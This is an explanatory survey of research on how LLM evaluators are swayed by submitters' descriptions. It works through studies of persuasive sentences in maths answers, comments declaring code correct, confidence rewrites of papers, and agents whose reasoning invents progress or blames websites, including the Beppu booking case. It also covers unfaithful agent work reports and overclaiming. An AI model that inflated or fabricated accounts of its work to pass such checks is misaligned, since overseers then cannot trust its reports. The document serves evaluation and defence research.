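# How a Description of Submitted Work Can Sway an LLM Evaluator

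## What an LLM evaluator reads and how it accepts work

An LLM evaluator, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model that decides whether submitted work meets its task. Companies and researchers use evaluators to grade answers, review code changes, assess papers and check whether an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) has finished its job. Evaluators are faster and cheaper than human graders, but researchers have measured a weakness in several settings. An evaluator may reject work and then accept the same work when its description changes.

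Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel room from 30 March. The agent clicks through a booking site, stops, and reports that it succeeded. A second model then reads some record of the run and answers "accept" or "reject". The same setup works for other tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a report.

In one example from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an agent had to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on 30 March, but it clicked 31 March. The evaluator, Gemini-2.5-Flash (since superseded by Google), rejected the run because the date was wrong. The researchers then rewrote the agent's written reasoning so that it gave the right date, without changing any clicks or screenshots, and the evaluator accepted the run.

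### What reaches the evaluator

The work product is what the submitter delivers, such as an answer, a code change, a paper, a file or a reservation. The description is anything the submitter says about the work product, inside it or beside it, so assurances about code in its comments count as description. One kind of description is the work report, the closing message in which an agent says what it did and achieved. The trajectory is the record of what the agent observed, wrote as reasoning and did during its run.

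| What the evaluator may receive | In the room booking | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The traveller's request, with dates | Whoever sets the task |
| Rubric (a list of criteria) | Right hotel, right dates, within budget | Whoever runs the evaluation |
| Work product | The reservation | The agent makes it; the hotel's database holds it |
| Work report | The closing message | The agent alone |
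| Observations in the trajectory | Screenshots of the site | The site and the recording software |
| Actions in the trajectory | Clicks and typed text | The agent chooses them; the software records them |
| Reasoning in the trajectory | Notes the agent wrote between clicks | The agent alone |
| Test output | The result of a query for the reservation | Whoever wrote and ran the test |

Only part of the trajectory is independent of the agent, though it looks like a single document. Screenshots come from the website, but the reasoning beside them is the agent's own account of what they show. An agent that fixes a bug also often writes and runs its own tests, so the test log can be genuine and still cover only the cases the agent picked.

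Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's transcript from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the material further into the task, the execution record, the final answer, the delivered workspace and, where available, a snapshot of the workspace from before the run. They label each piece of evidence "record" if it comes only from the logged tool calls, or "world" if it comes from inspecting the delivered state.

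The bug-fix version of the case shows that an agent can make a real code change and still report its effect falsely. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to set up the tables and stated that the tables would now exist when other components needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's setup routine was discarding every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. An evaluator comparing the report with the list of edited files would have found that they matched.

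When an agent is asked to write a report, the doubtful claim is often about effort, such as a claim to have read all the files. Overclaiming means reporting work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) counts a run with incomplete coverage as overclaimed when the delivered work explicitly claims full reading, the agent never touched at least one of the claimed files, and no stated qualification excuses the gap. The study's evaluator, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's final reply and saved report, along with a measured list of which files' contents had and had not reached the agent, so it did not have to rely only on the agent's word.

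An evaluator also reads text that the submitter didn't write. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator in deployment rarely gets the task alone. Its prompt may already include a human reviewer's note or a label from a cheaper first-pass screen, and either can hint at an answer.

### The verdict as a function

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define the ordinary LLM evaluator as a function J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation and C is the context supplied with it. To study descriptions it helps to give them a slot of their own:

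verdict = J(task, work, description)

Here "work" means the work product and the real evidence about it, such as screenshots and test logs. A verdict is persuasion-sensitive if it changes when the task and the work stay the same and only unsupported claims in the description change. The Beppu verdict meets this definition.

An LLM evaluator can return different verdicts on identical input, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence that the description swayed it. To account for this, Brown and colleagues ran each item three times with their added note and three times without it, then compared the majority verdicts. Sensitivity is also different from error, because an empty assurance can push an evaluator towards the right verdict without giving it any evidence for that verdict.

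A description can sway a verdict without containing a false statement. Framing means presenting the same content in a way that suggests a particular conclusion, for example, when an agent calls a failed page load a brief delay.

Persuasion gives the evaluator a claim about the work and leaves it to do its assigned job with that claim in view. A hidden instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection, is text in the submission that tries to replace the job itself, for instance by ordering a particular verdict. A filter that looks for commands will miss persuasion, because there may be no command to find. Nor do claims need the help of one: Brown and colleagues compared notes asserting that an error was present with notes asking the evaluator to check for it, and the assertions moved the evaluator far more. (A request to check is much milder than an injected order, so the result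 does not rank persuasion against injection.)

The fixed packet makes this problem worse because, as You et al. stress, it may leave out a file's contents, a database record or a live web page. If the evaluator can't access the hotel's database and the screenshots stop before the confirmation page, the closing message is the only relevant information left. One obvious response is redaction, which removes the description before the evaluator sees the work product. Another is evidence-based checking, which bases the decision on tests, logs, files or the live state of a system. This adds enough evidence to the "work" slot that little depends on the description.

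### When a description deserves weight

It would be a mistake to conclude that an evaluator should ignore everything a submitter says. A description is evidence to the extent that good work and bad work tend to come with different descriptions. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the work is good divided by the probability that it is bad. The likelihood ratio is how often good work comes with this description divided by how often bad work does.

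Suppose that 60% of submissions are good, so the prior odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and that agents claim success for all the good work and 95% of the bad. The likelihood ratio of a success claim is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and the posterior odds are about 1.58. The claim raises the probability that the work is good from 60% to about 61%. An evaluator that goes from doubtful to confident after reading it has updated far more than the claim justifies.

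Suppose the evaluator sees a passing test log instead of the claim, and that 95% of good work and 10% of bad work would produce such a log. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, the posterior odds are 14.25, and belief that the work is good rises to about 93%. Adding the success claim to the log changes that belief by less than half a percentage point, assuming the claim and the log are independent given the quality of the work.

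By the same figures, an admission of failure is very informative. In this example, only bad work comes without a success claim, so an evaluator that sees no claim can reject the work with certainty. Redaction removes that information along with the empty assurances.

These ratios depend on how submitters behave. The success claim is weak evidence here because agents attach it to nearly all bad work, and it would be strong evidence if they attached it to only 5% of bad work. The actual rate needs to be measured. The ratio can also drift towards 1 as submitters learn which phrases go with acceptance and add them to bad work. A test log can lose its value as evidence in the same way if the submitter writes the tests.

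*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of this situation, to language models. In the theory, a sender publicly commits to a rule for which signal it will send in each state, and a receiver who knows the rule updates by Bayes' rule and then acts. Averaged over the signals, the receiver's updated beliefs must equal the prior. In the example, 98 of every 100 submissions carry the claim, which puts the receiver's belief at 61.2%. The other two don't carry it, which puts the belief at zero, so the average is 60%.

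A perfectly rational receiver can still accept bad work. Suppose the evaluator accepts work only when it believes the work is at least 70% likely to be good. If agents claim success for all their good work and 95% of their bad work, a claim brings that belief to only 61%, and the evaluator rejects everything. If they claim success for only 64% of their bad work, the belief reaches 70%. The evaluator then accepts about 86% of submissions, and 30% of those it accepts are bad. Agents therefore get more bad work accepted by making fewer false claims. How far this applies to real evaluators is unclear. The theory assumes that the receiver knows the sender's rule, but few people running an evaluator know the rule followed by the agents they grade. Cheng and You's experiments also concern opinions on debated topics, not the acceptance of work.

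### Counting the errors

Three rates describe how an evaluator behaves. The counts below are invented. They cover 100 submissions, 60 of them good, each judged once with a plain description and once with an embellished one.

| | 60 good items | 40 failed items |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with the plain description | 54 | 8 |
| Accepted with the embellished description | 57 | 16 |

Recall is the share of successful work that the evaluator accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of failed work that it accepts. With the plain description, the evaluator accepts 54 of 60 successful submissions (90% recall) and 8 of 40 failed ones (a 20% false positive rate). With the embellished description, recall rises to 95% and the false positive rate to 40%.

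The flip rate is the share of correctly rejected items that the evaluator accepts once the description changes. In the example, the evaluator at first accepted 8 failed items and rejected 32. If those 8 stay accepted when the total accepted rises to 16, then 8 of the 32 have flipped, which is 25%. Papers define the rate differently. *Gaming the Judge* counts only flips from rejection to acceptance, while the "harmful flip rate" of Brown and colleagues also includes good work that the evaluator wrongly rejects after reading a false note. Papers also report increases in both absolute and relative terms, so the rise from 20% to 40% may appear as 20 percentage points or as 100%.

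The false positive rate and recall have to be read together. An evaluator that rejects everything has a false positive rate and a flip rate of zero, but its recall is also zero. A defence that only makes the evaluator stricter will look good on false positive rate and flip rate, even if it lowers recall.

Errors of both kinds also distort the headline figure, the share of work accepted. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through an evaluator that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. It overstates quality whenever fewer than 75% of the answers are really correct, and understates it above that point. Their remedy is to estimate the two error rates on a sample that humans have labelled and then solve for the true share:

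true share = (accepted share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

With the plain descriptions in the table, the evaluator accepts 62% of the work, and the formula gives the correct true share of 60%. Embellished descriptions raise the accepted share to 73%. With the error rates from the plain descriptions, the formula then gives a true share of about 76%, although none of the work has improved. The correction depends on accurate error rates, and these can shift unnoticed when submitters change how they describe their work.

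### The first systematic study

The practice of using LLMs as judges took shape in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic study. The paper credits the team's earlier blog post and several other recent papers with having tried the idea. It describes judges that choose between two answers, score a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. Results such as GPT-4's on MT-Bench, the paper's set of 80 two-turn questions, made it reasonable to hand grading over to models. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes in which neither side called a tie, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%.

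The paper also found that verdicts depended on the order and length of the answers, not only their quality. It tested three judges that are now long obsolete: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%, mostly because the judges favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. The researchers also took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the same list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.

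Position and length are not claims about the work, so neither finding shows persuasion as defined above. A smaller test in the same paper comes closer. GPT-4 could solve certain elementary maths problems when they were posed separately, but when it read wrong answers to them, it marked those answers as right. Across ten maths questions, it passed an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments. When it first solved each problem without seeing the submitted answers, then graded against its own solution, the figure fell to 3 of 20.

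## Confident wording and assurances inside answers, code and papers

In four studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether a claim alone can change an LLM evaluator's verdict on mathematics answers, computer programs and research papers. They kept the work the same, changed only the wording around it, and compared the evaluator's marks before and after.

### Seven kinds of plea in a maths answer

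In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding a persuasive sentence to a wrong mathematics solution changes the score an evaluator gives it. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks (MATH, MathQA, MMLU, AMC, GSM8K and SVAMP), which range from elementary arithmetic to college-level problems. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with deliberate mistakes, such as an arithmetic error, a flawed argument or misused notation. An evaluator scored each solution from 0 to 5, then scored it again with the persuasive sentence added.

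They wrote sentences for seven techniques, grouped under Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: logic, emotion and credibility. The results below come from four evaluators that newer models have since replaced: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each evaluator was tested on six benchmarks, giving 24 cases per technique.

| Technique | What the added sentence does | Cases in which the score rose (of 24) | Average rise in those cases | Average change over all 24 |
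|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (logic) | Suggests that the evaluator has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Majority (logic) | Claims that most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Flattery (emotion) | Praises the evaluator's expertise | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Reciprocity (emotion) | Points to the submitter's effort and asks for fair treatment in return | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
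| Pity (emotion) | Admits weaknesses and mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |
| Authority (credibility) | Claims that an expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Identity (credibility) | Links approval to the evaluator's own role and values | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |

The paper's own averages, in the fourth column, leave out every case in which the score fell. The last column includes those cases, and by that measure two of the seven techniques lowered scores overall.

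The largest rise in the group was 8%, when the consistency sentence lifted the average score GPT-3.5 gave on the AMC problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Most rises were well under 0.2 points. GPT-4o's scores fell in 28 of its 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and a claim of majority support lowered them on all six benchmarks. Every evaluator tested gave a higher score in response to at least one added sentence, and in that sense Hwang and colleagues are right to conclude that all of them are vulnerable. On average, though, GPT-4o marked the embellished solutions about 0.7% lower.

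Even without any attempt at persuasion, all four evaluators scored the wrong solutions generously, with averages between 2.58 and 4.40 out of 5. This is probably partly because the grading prompt asked for a single score covering correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, so a tidy wrong answer could still earn a good part of the marks.

The full study covered 14 evaluators, and larger ones were not reliably harder to sway. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the consistency sentence raised scores by an average of 3.7% at 1 billion parameters, 8.5% at 3 billion, 7.9% at 7 billion, 2.4% at 14 billion and 4.0% at 72 billion. The largest increase was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, whose AMC scores rose by 53% when the solution included a claim of expert approval. The same claim raised that model's scores by about 5% at most on the other five benchmarks, and AMC supplied only 40 problems, so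 the jump may not be typical of small models.

Two techniques together raised scores more than either alone. The best of the 21 possible pairs, consistency with identity, raised the scores of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by an average of 7.8%, compared with 2.4% and 1.5% for the two used separately. A typical pair would probably have a smaller effect.

The researchers also asked the same Qwen model to choose between two solutions, A and B, for each of 100 MATH questions. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel out position effects. Without persuasion, A won 36% of the comparisons, B won 41% and the rest were ties. Six of the seven techniques raised A's share to some degree when added to its solution. A consistency sentence raised it to 42%, while B's share fell only to 40.5%, so the sentence seems to have worked mainly by turning ties into wins for A. Chance could account for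 a good part of this gain, which is only six questions in a hundred.

### Comments that vouch for code

An accept-or-reject verdict shows the practical damage more directly than a score does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked evaluators whether programs written by people for a beginners' programming contest were correct. They used 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect program per problem, and stripped out all the original comments. Then they made one of six changes that left each program's behaviour untouched:

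- a comment declaring the code correct
- a comment attributing the code to an expert
- a comment attributing it to a beginner
- comments that misdescribe what the code does
- random strings of letters in place of the variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses

The declaration of correctness raised acceptance in every model and every language. The table averages the published results over the five languages. Newer models have replaced all six evaluators.

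| Evaluator | Recall, plain code | Recall, declared correct | False positive rate, plain code | False positive rate, declared correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 93% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 55% | 10% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 88% | 35% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 82% | 21% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 79% | 21% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 54% | 10% | 34% |

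Moon and colleagues do not report a flip rate, but these figures give a minimum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly rejected 79% of the incorrect programs without a comment and 63% with one, so at least a fifth of its correct rejections must have flipped. Calculated the same way, the minimum ranges from 9% for GPT-4o mini to 28% for the larger Llama model.

The comment made the evaluators more lenient towards good and bad code alike. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap between recall and false positive rate was 45 percentage points both with and without the comment, so the model separated good code from bad about as well as before. If every submitter added the comment, whoever runs the evaluator could in principle correct for it by setting a stricter bar. The harm is greater when only some submitters add it. Claude accepted 37% of incorrect programs with the comment and 66% of correct programs without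 it, so the gap would shrink to 29 points if only incorrect programs carried the comment.

Comments naming an expert author had little effect, even though they also vouched for the code. They changed the false positive rate by at most about two points on average in any of the six models. In the maths study, a claim of expert approval raised average scores by about 5% for GPT-3.5 and about 1% for the two Qwen models, but not for GPT-4o. The two studies differ in task, in wording and in whether the evaluator had to reason before giving its verdict, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

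Some of the changes lowered acceptance. When a comment attributed the code to a beginner, recall (the share of correct programs accepted) fell from 66% to 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 86% to 81% for GPT-4o. Comments that misdescribed the program had a much larger effect. GPT-4o's recall fell from 86% without comments to 62% with the false descriptions, and its false positive rate fell from 40% to 23%. In one case that Moon and colleagues examined, the evaluator used the false description in its reasoning to justify rejecting working code. A developer who accidentally leaves an outdated comment in a working program could run into the same problem.

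The meaningless variable names raised acceptance in 80% of the cases. They added an average of 10 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false positive rate, far more than the expert comments did. Moon and colleagues suggest that the evaluators may read long names as a sign of sophistication. A simpler explanation is that errors are harder to find in code with unreadable names. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation, because the evaluator's reasoning went wrong after the renaming. Only the examples with a declaration of correctness or an expert's name look like persuasion, because in those the evaluator reasoned soundly and still reached the wrong verdict.

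Adding one unused function had no consistent effect. Adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false positive rate on Python from about 37% to 53%, but it also made the programs several times longer, so the increase may come from the familiar preference for length.

Moon and colleagues note that misleading comments affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o mini, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama more than the 8-billion one. But the smaller models' scores had less room to change. The small Llama accepted only 21% of correct programs without the comments, so its recall could not have fallen by the 24 points that GPT-4o lost. The declaration of correctness, where its scores had plenty of room to change, affected it more than any other model.

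### Labels on one of two answers

An evaluator may also read descriptions placed beside the work. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, added short notes about the candidate answers to the evaluator's prompt without changing the answers. They used 5,352 pairs of answers from an existing benchmark, covering writing code, repairing code and writing unit tests. In each pair, one answer had passed verification and the other had failed. One of the twelve possible influences they tested was the order of the answers. The other eleven were notes that either described the first answer or contrasted it with the second.

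The researchers used two small Qwen models as evaluators, which had to pick one answer. They ran each model with the correct answer first and again with it second, which shows how often the model followed the note when the note favoured the wrong answer. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on the code-writing task.

| Note about the first answer | Chose it when it was correct | Chose it when it was wrong |
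|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 56% |
| Confident in tone (the other hesitant) | 93% | 92% |
| A refined version of the other | 87% | 83% |
| In line with an expert handbook | 78% | 76% |
| Shows its reasoning step by step | 74% | 68% |
| From a well-known model | 66% | 61% |
| In a style that most developers prefer | 58% | 53% |
| Long and highly detailed | 30% | 28% |

When the note called the first answer confident, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and the correctness of the code made almost no difference. But the model was a poor evaluator even without a note, picking the first answer only 5 percentage points more often when it was correct. Qwen3-4B was better at telling the answers apart and harder to sway. The confidence note raised its choice of the first answer by about 9 points, whether or not that answer was correct. However, the generic Qwen model gave a verdict in the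 required format on only about 44% of inputs, so its results deserve less weight.

This model avoided an answer that a note described as long, whereas Zheng and colleagues' padding test would suggest that it would prefer that answer. A statement about a property may sway an evaluator in a different direction from the property itself.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a proprietary GPT model. When the correct answer came first and a note called it confident, accuracy rose from 80% to 89% on writing code and from 83% to 92% on repairing it. To save money, they reported results for this model only with the note on the correct answer. The rise could therefore mean that the model followed the note or that it judged more carefully. Results with the note on the wrong answer would distinguish the two. The falls in accuracy are easier to interpret. Attributing the correct unit test to a well-known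 model cut accuracy from 77% to 63%, which no sensible use of the note would explain.

### Papers rewritten to sound more or less sure

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the four studies, changed the style of whole papers instead of inserting a sentence. It used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in confident language and once in cautious language, with instructions to keep every claim, number and citation. Six evaluators then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as acceptance.

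| Evaluator | Average rating: original | Confident | Cautious | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
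| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six evaluators rated the confident version higher on average, each by a statistically significant margin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its decision in favour of the confident version for about one paper in five. The confident version also did better with two shorter sets of reviewing instructions, and in both the accepted and the rejected half of the sample.

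Some reversals would have happened anyway, because these models rate the same paper differently on different runs. A second pair of rewrites, one resembling the English of a native writer and the other that of a non-native writer, gives an idea of how many. None of the six models significantly preferred either version, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still accepted only the native version of 11.1% of papers and only the non-native version of 10.9%. Its 15.1% and 10.1% for the confidence rewrites are therefore mostly noise, with a net effect of about 5 points. The net effect is 18 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12 for GLM 4.7 and just under 5 for GPT-5.5.

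Confident wording helps much less when the confident version is compared with the original paper. Only two of the six evaluators, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, rated the confident version higher than the original, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated it significantly lower. All six rated the cautious version lower than the original. This is partly because the confident versions were much closer to the original text than the cautious versions were. The originals contained 1.5 hedges (words such as "may" or "suggests") per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones.

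To find out which words mattered, the researchers made targeted edits and reran three of the evaluators. They mainly found a penalty for hedging: adding hedges to the confident version lowered ratings in all three. Removing boosters (words such as "clearly" or "demonstrates") significantly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings, and adding boosters to the cautious version lowered its ratings.

### How large the effects are

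The average shift in scores is a poor predictor of how many verdicts will change. In the paper study, cautious language lowered Qwen3 VL's scores by an average of 0.31 points and GPT-5.5's by only 0.14, yet GPT-5.5 reversed many more decisions. Qwen3 VL gave most papers about 8, far above the acceptance line, so a drop of a third of a point rarely changed its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average ratings were close to the line, had the largest net change in decisions.

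The maths results can't be turned into an error rate because Hwang and colleagues set no pass mark, and their averages don't show how the change was distributed. An average rise of 0.06 could mean that every wrong solution gained a little, or that about one in 17 gained a full point and the rest gained nothing.

The other three studies did record verdicts, though each calculated its percentages on a different base. A declaration of correctness raised the false positive rate on code by 8 to 25 percentage points. A note about confidence made a very weak evaluator choose the wrong program 36 points more often, and a somewhat better one about 9 points more often. Among the four evaluators whose ratings fell near the acceptance line, confident language in papers produced a net change of 5 to 18 points in decisions, counted over all papers, whether or not they deserved acceptance. The first result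 is the best measure of how much an unsupported assurance distorts verdicts, because those evaluators accepted or rejected programs known to be right or wrong.

Across these studies, self-deprecation lowered marks more dependably than boasting raised them. A comment attributing code to an expert barely affected verdicts, while one attributing it to a beginner reduced recall in all six models, by 1.5 to 14 points. Hedges hurt papers, while boosters did little to help them. In the maths study, the pity sentences, which conceded that the solution had weaknesses, were the least successful of the seven. The solutions really were wrong, so the evaluators that marked them down moved in the right direction. The clear exception to this pattern is the flat statement that the code is correct, which raised acceptance everywhere.

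The paper study is also the one with recent models. Its three proprietary evaluators, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are much more capable than any model in the two 2025 studies, though newer releases have since overtaken them. Their results are good evidence that sensitivity to wording didn't disappear with the older generation. They are weaker evidence about assurances, because rewriting a paper's style is different from adding a comment assuring the evaluator that a program is correct. The small net effect on GPT-5.5 doesn't show that it would ignore such a comment, and its low ratings left few papers near the threshold anyway.

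All four studies also used bare prompts and real or purpose-made work. None tested deployed code reviewers, which also see the stated purpose of a change, or papers with entirely fabricated results. Hwang and colleagues and Moon and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing the evaluator's instructions, but this helped only partly at best.

### Whether confidence is a fair sign of quality

An evaluator that prefers confident writing might be responding to real evidence that the work is sound. An author with a solid result will often state it plainly, while one with a shaky result has reason to hedge.

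The code study rules out better quality as the reason the work was favoured. A comment doesn't change what a program does, the researchers checked that the altered programs still compiled, and the prompt asked only whether the code did its job. The Qwen half of *Bias in the Loop* also rules this out, because the note led Qwen to choose the first answer more often even when that answer was wrong. The GPT half can't rule it out, because the note was always on the right answer.

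The maths study comes close. It compares each solution with the same solution plus one sentence, so the mathematics can't have improved. However, the prompt asked for a mark on clarity, and a sentence about the submitter's care is arguably part of the presentation. That argument seems weak for a sentence claiming that the evaluator has approved similar work before. The materials also have a small gap, because the human checkers confirmed that each solution had a coherent, traceable argument but did not label the answers as right or wrong.

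The objection is stronger for the papers. A language model rewrote whole documents, and it is difficult to add that many hedges without weakening some claims. An automatic test of factual consistency gave the confident versions 0.965 out of 1 and the cautious versions 0.895. The cautious versions' score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and boosters before comparing, so hedging accounts for much of the difference but not all. A paper that hedges a firm result is also arguably worse. Human reviewers might have marked the cautious versions down too, but the researchers did not ask any to read them.

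The detailed ratings are the best evidence that the evaluators did not merely dislike the prose of the less confident versions. All six gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, but only three did so for clarity, where a dislike of the prose should have shown up. In the comparison of native and non-native rewrites, four of the six evaluators gave the native version better marks for clarity, while soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed, as expected if they were responding to the prose alone.

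None of these designs can test a second version of the defence. If good work does come with more confident wording in real submissions, an evaluator that can't fully check the work is right to give the wording some weight, even though it would fail any experiment that assigns wording regardless of quality. GPT-4o accepted 40% of the incorrect programs when they had no comment, so it was uncertain enough for such a cue to be useful. Settling the matter would require measuring how often good and bad submissions carry each kind of wording. The finding that evaluators penalise hedging in accepted and rejected papers alike doesn't settle it, because it doesn't show which group hedges more.

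Treating wording as evidence of quality is hardest to defend for bare assurances, because submitters with bad code can just as easily declare it correct. It is more plausible for hedges, which authors rarely add to look better. But if an evaluator treats hedges as a sign of weak work, authors have a reason to remove them even where a result is uncertain, and readers of the paper won't learn about uncertainty the authors knew of.

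## Invented progress and invented results

The comments and notes in the studies above mostly praised the work without reporting specific events. A description can also report specific things that never happened, such as a filter the agent didn't apply or an experiment nobody ran. These claims ought to be easier to catch than vague praise, because an evaluator that has a record of the work can check them against it. *Gaming the Judge* (Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues, January 2026) tested this on web agents, where the evaluator had the full record. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested it on research papers, where the reviewers had only the paper.

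### Two agents with nearly equal success

*Gaming the Judge* first ran two agents on 50 randomly chosen web tasks, such as booking and shopping. Both agents used GPT-5-mini and differed only in their instructions for writing down their reasoning. One described problems plainly, while the other wrote confidently and treated any problem as minor.

The two agents completed nearly the same share of the tasks, but the evaluators overestimated the confident agent's success rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 percentage points and GPT-4o by 22.9. That is about ten or eleven tasks out of 50.

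Some of this surplus is probably ordinary leniency, since GPT-4o also accepted 29% of failed runs with unaltered reasoning in the larger experiment described below. But the plain agent would have benefited from the same leniency, and both evaluators still rated the confident agent substantially higher. The two agents may also have failed in different ways and left different screenshots, which is harder to discount. An agent reads its own earlier notes, so instructions about tone can change what it does next.

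### Changing only the reasoning

The second experiment removed this problem by using 800 recorded runs covering 659 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's reasoning at each step, but the researchers left every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine evaluators judged the runs with the original reasoning and again with the rewritten version.

In the Beppu booking, for example, the agent clicked on the wrong date and wrote in its original note only that it needed to select 30 March. The rewriting changed this to a claim that the agent had selected the date and the site had confirmed it. A later note described a three-night stay with both dates set correctly. The agent then filtered for packages with breakfast and dinner and chose a room, exactly as in the original.

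When Gemini-2.5-Flash accepted the rewritten run, it praised the filters and described the package as matching "the requested stay", but did not mention the click on 31 March. That click was in the written list of actions, so the evaluator could have caught the error without looking at a screenshot.

The researchers tried five kinds of rewriting:

- a confident tone, with no new claims
- a slow and careful tone, with no new claims
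- invented progress, such as steps completed or results displayed
- blame placed on the website for problems that the record did not show
- a reinterpretation of the task that made the agent's actions look appropriate

Invented progress had the largest effect on average. It raised the false positive rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, while a confident tone typically raised it by 5 to 10 points. The careful tone had the smallest effect. Blaming the website raised Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate by 7.8 points, an increase equal to half its original level. The researchers class the reinterpreted task with the inventions, but it is closer to framing because they told the rewriting model not to fabricate anything in that condition.

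Evaluators differed as much as the kinds of rewriting did. The table covers six of the nine. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

| Evaluator | Recall, original reasoning | False positive rate, original reasoning | Rise with invented progress (points) | False positive rate, invented progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 6% | About 7.5 | About 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 16% | About 7.5 | About 23% |
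| GPT-4o | 92% | 29% | 27 | 56% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 94% | 31% | 20 to 30 | Over 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93% | 35% | At least 15 | Over 50% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91% | 42% | About 36 | About 78% |

(The paper names GLM-4.1V and Qwen as the evaluators with the highest false positive rates under invented progress, which doesn't fit its own figures for Pixtral.)

The published rates imply that 440 of the 800 runs had succeeded and 360 had failed. GPT-4o therefore accepted about 105 failed runs at first and about 203 once the reasoning contained invented progress. Its flip rate was 41.8%, meaning that it switched to accepting roughly 107 of the 255 runs it had correctly rejected. Because the total rose by only about 98, a few verdicts must have changed from acceptance to rejection.

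According to the paper's abstract, manipulation raised false positive rates by "up to 90%". This is a relative increase, close to the near-doubling for GPT-4o, not a rise of 90 percentage points. Relative increases can also mislead when comparing evaluators. The rate for o4-mini more than doubled, but even after the rewriting, o4-mini accepted a smaller share of failed runs than GPT-4o had before it.

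Accuracy on the original runs was a poor predictor of which evaluators would be swayed. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V all had an F1 score of about 0.85 on those runs. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded.) Yet invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate more than three times as much as Claude's. The original false positive rate was a better predictor, since the evaluators with the lowest rates also had the smallest increases. Warning the evaluator or giving it more computation reduced the effect of invented progress but did not remove it.

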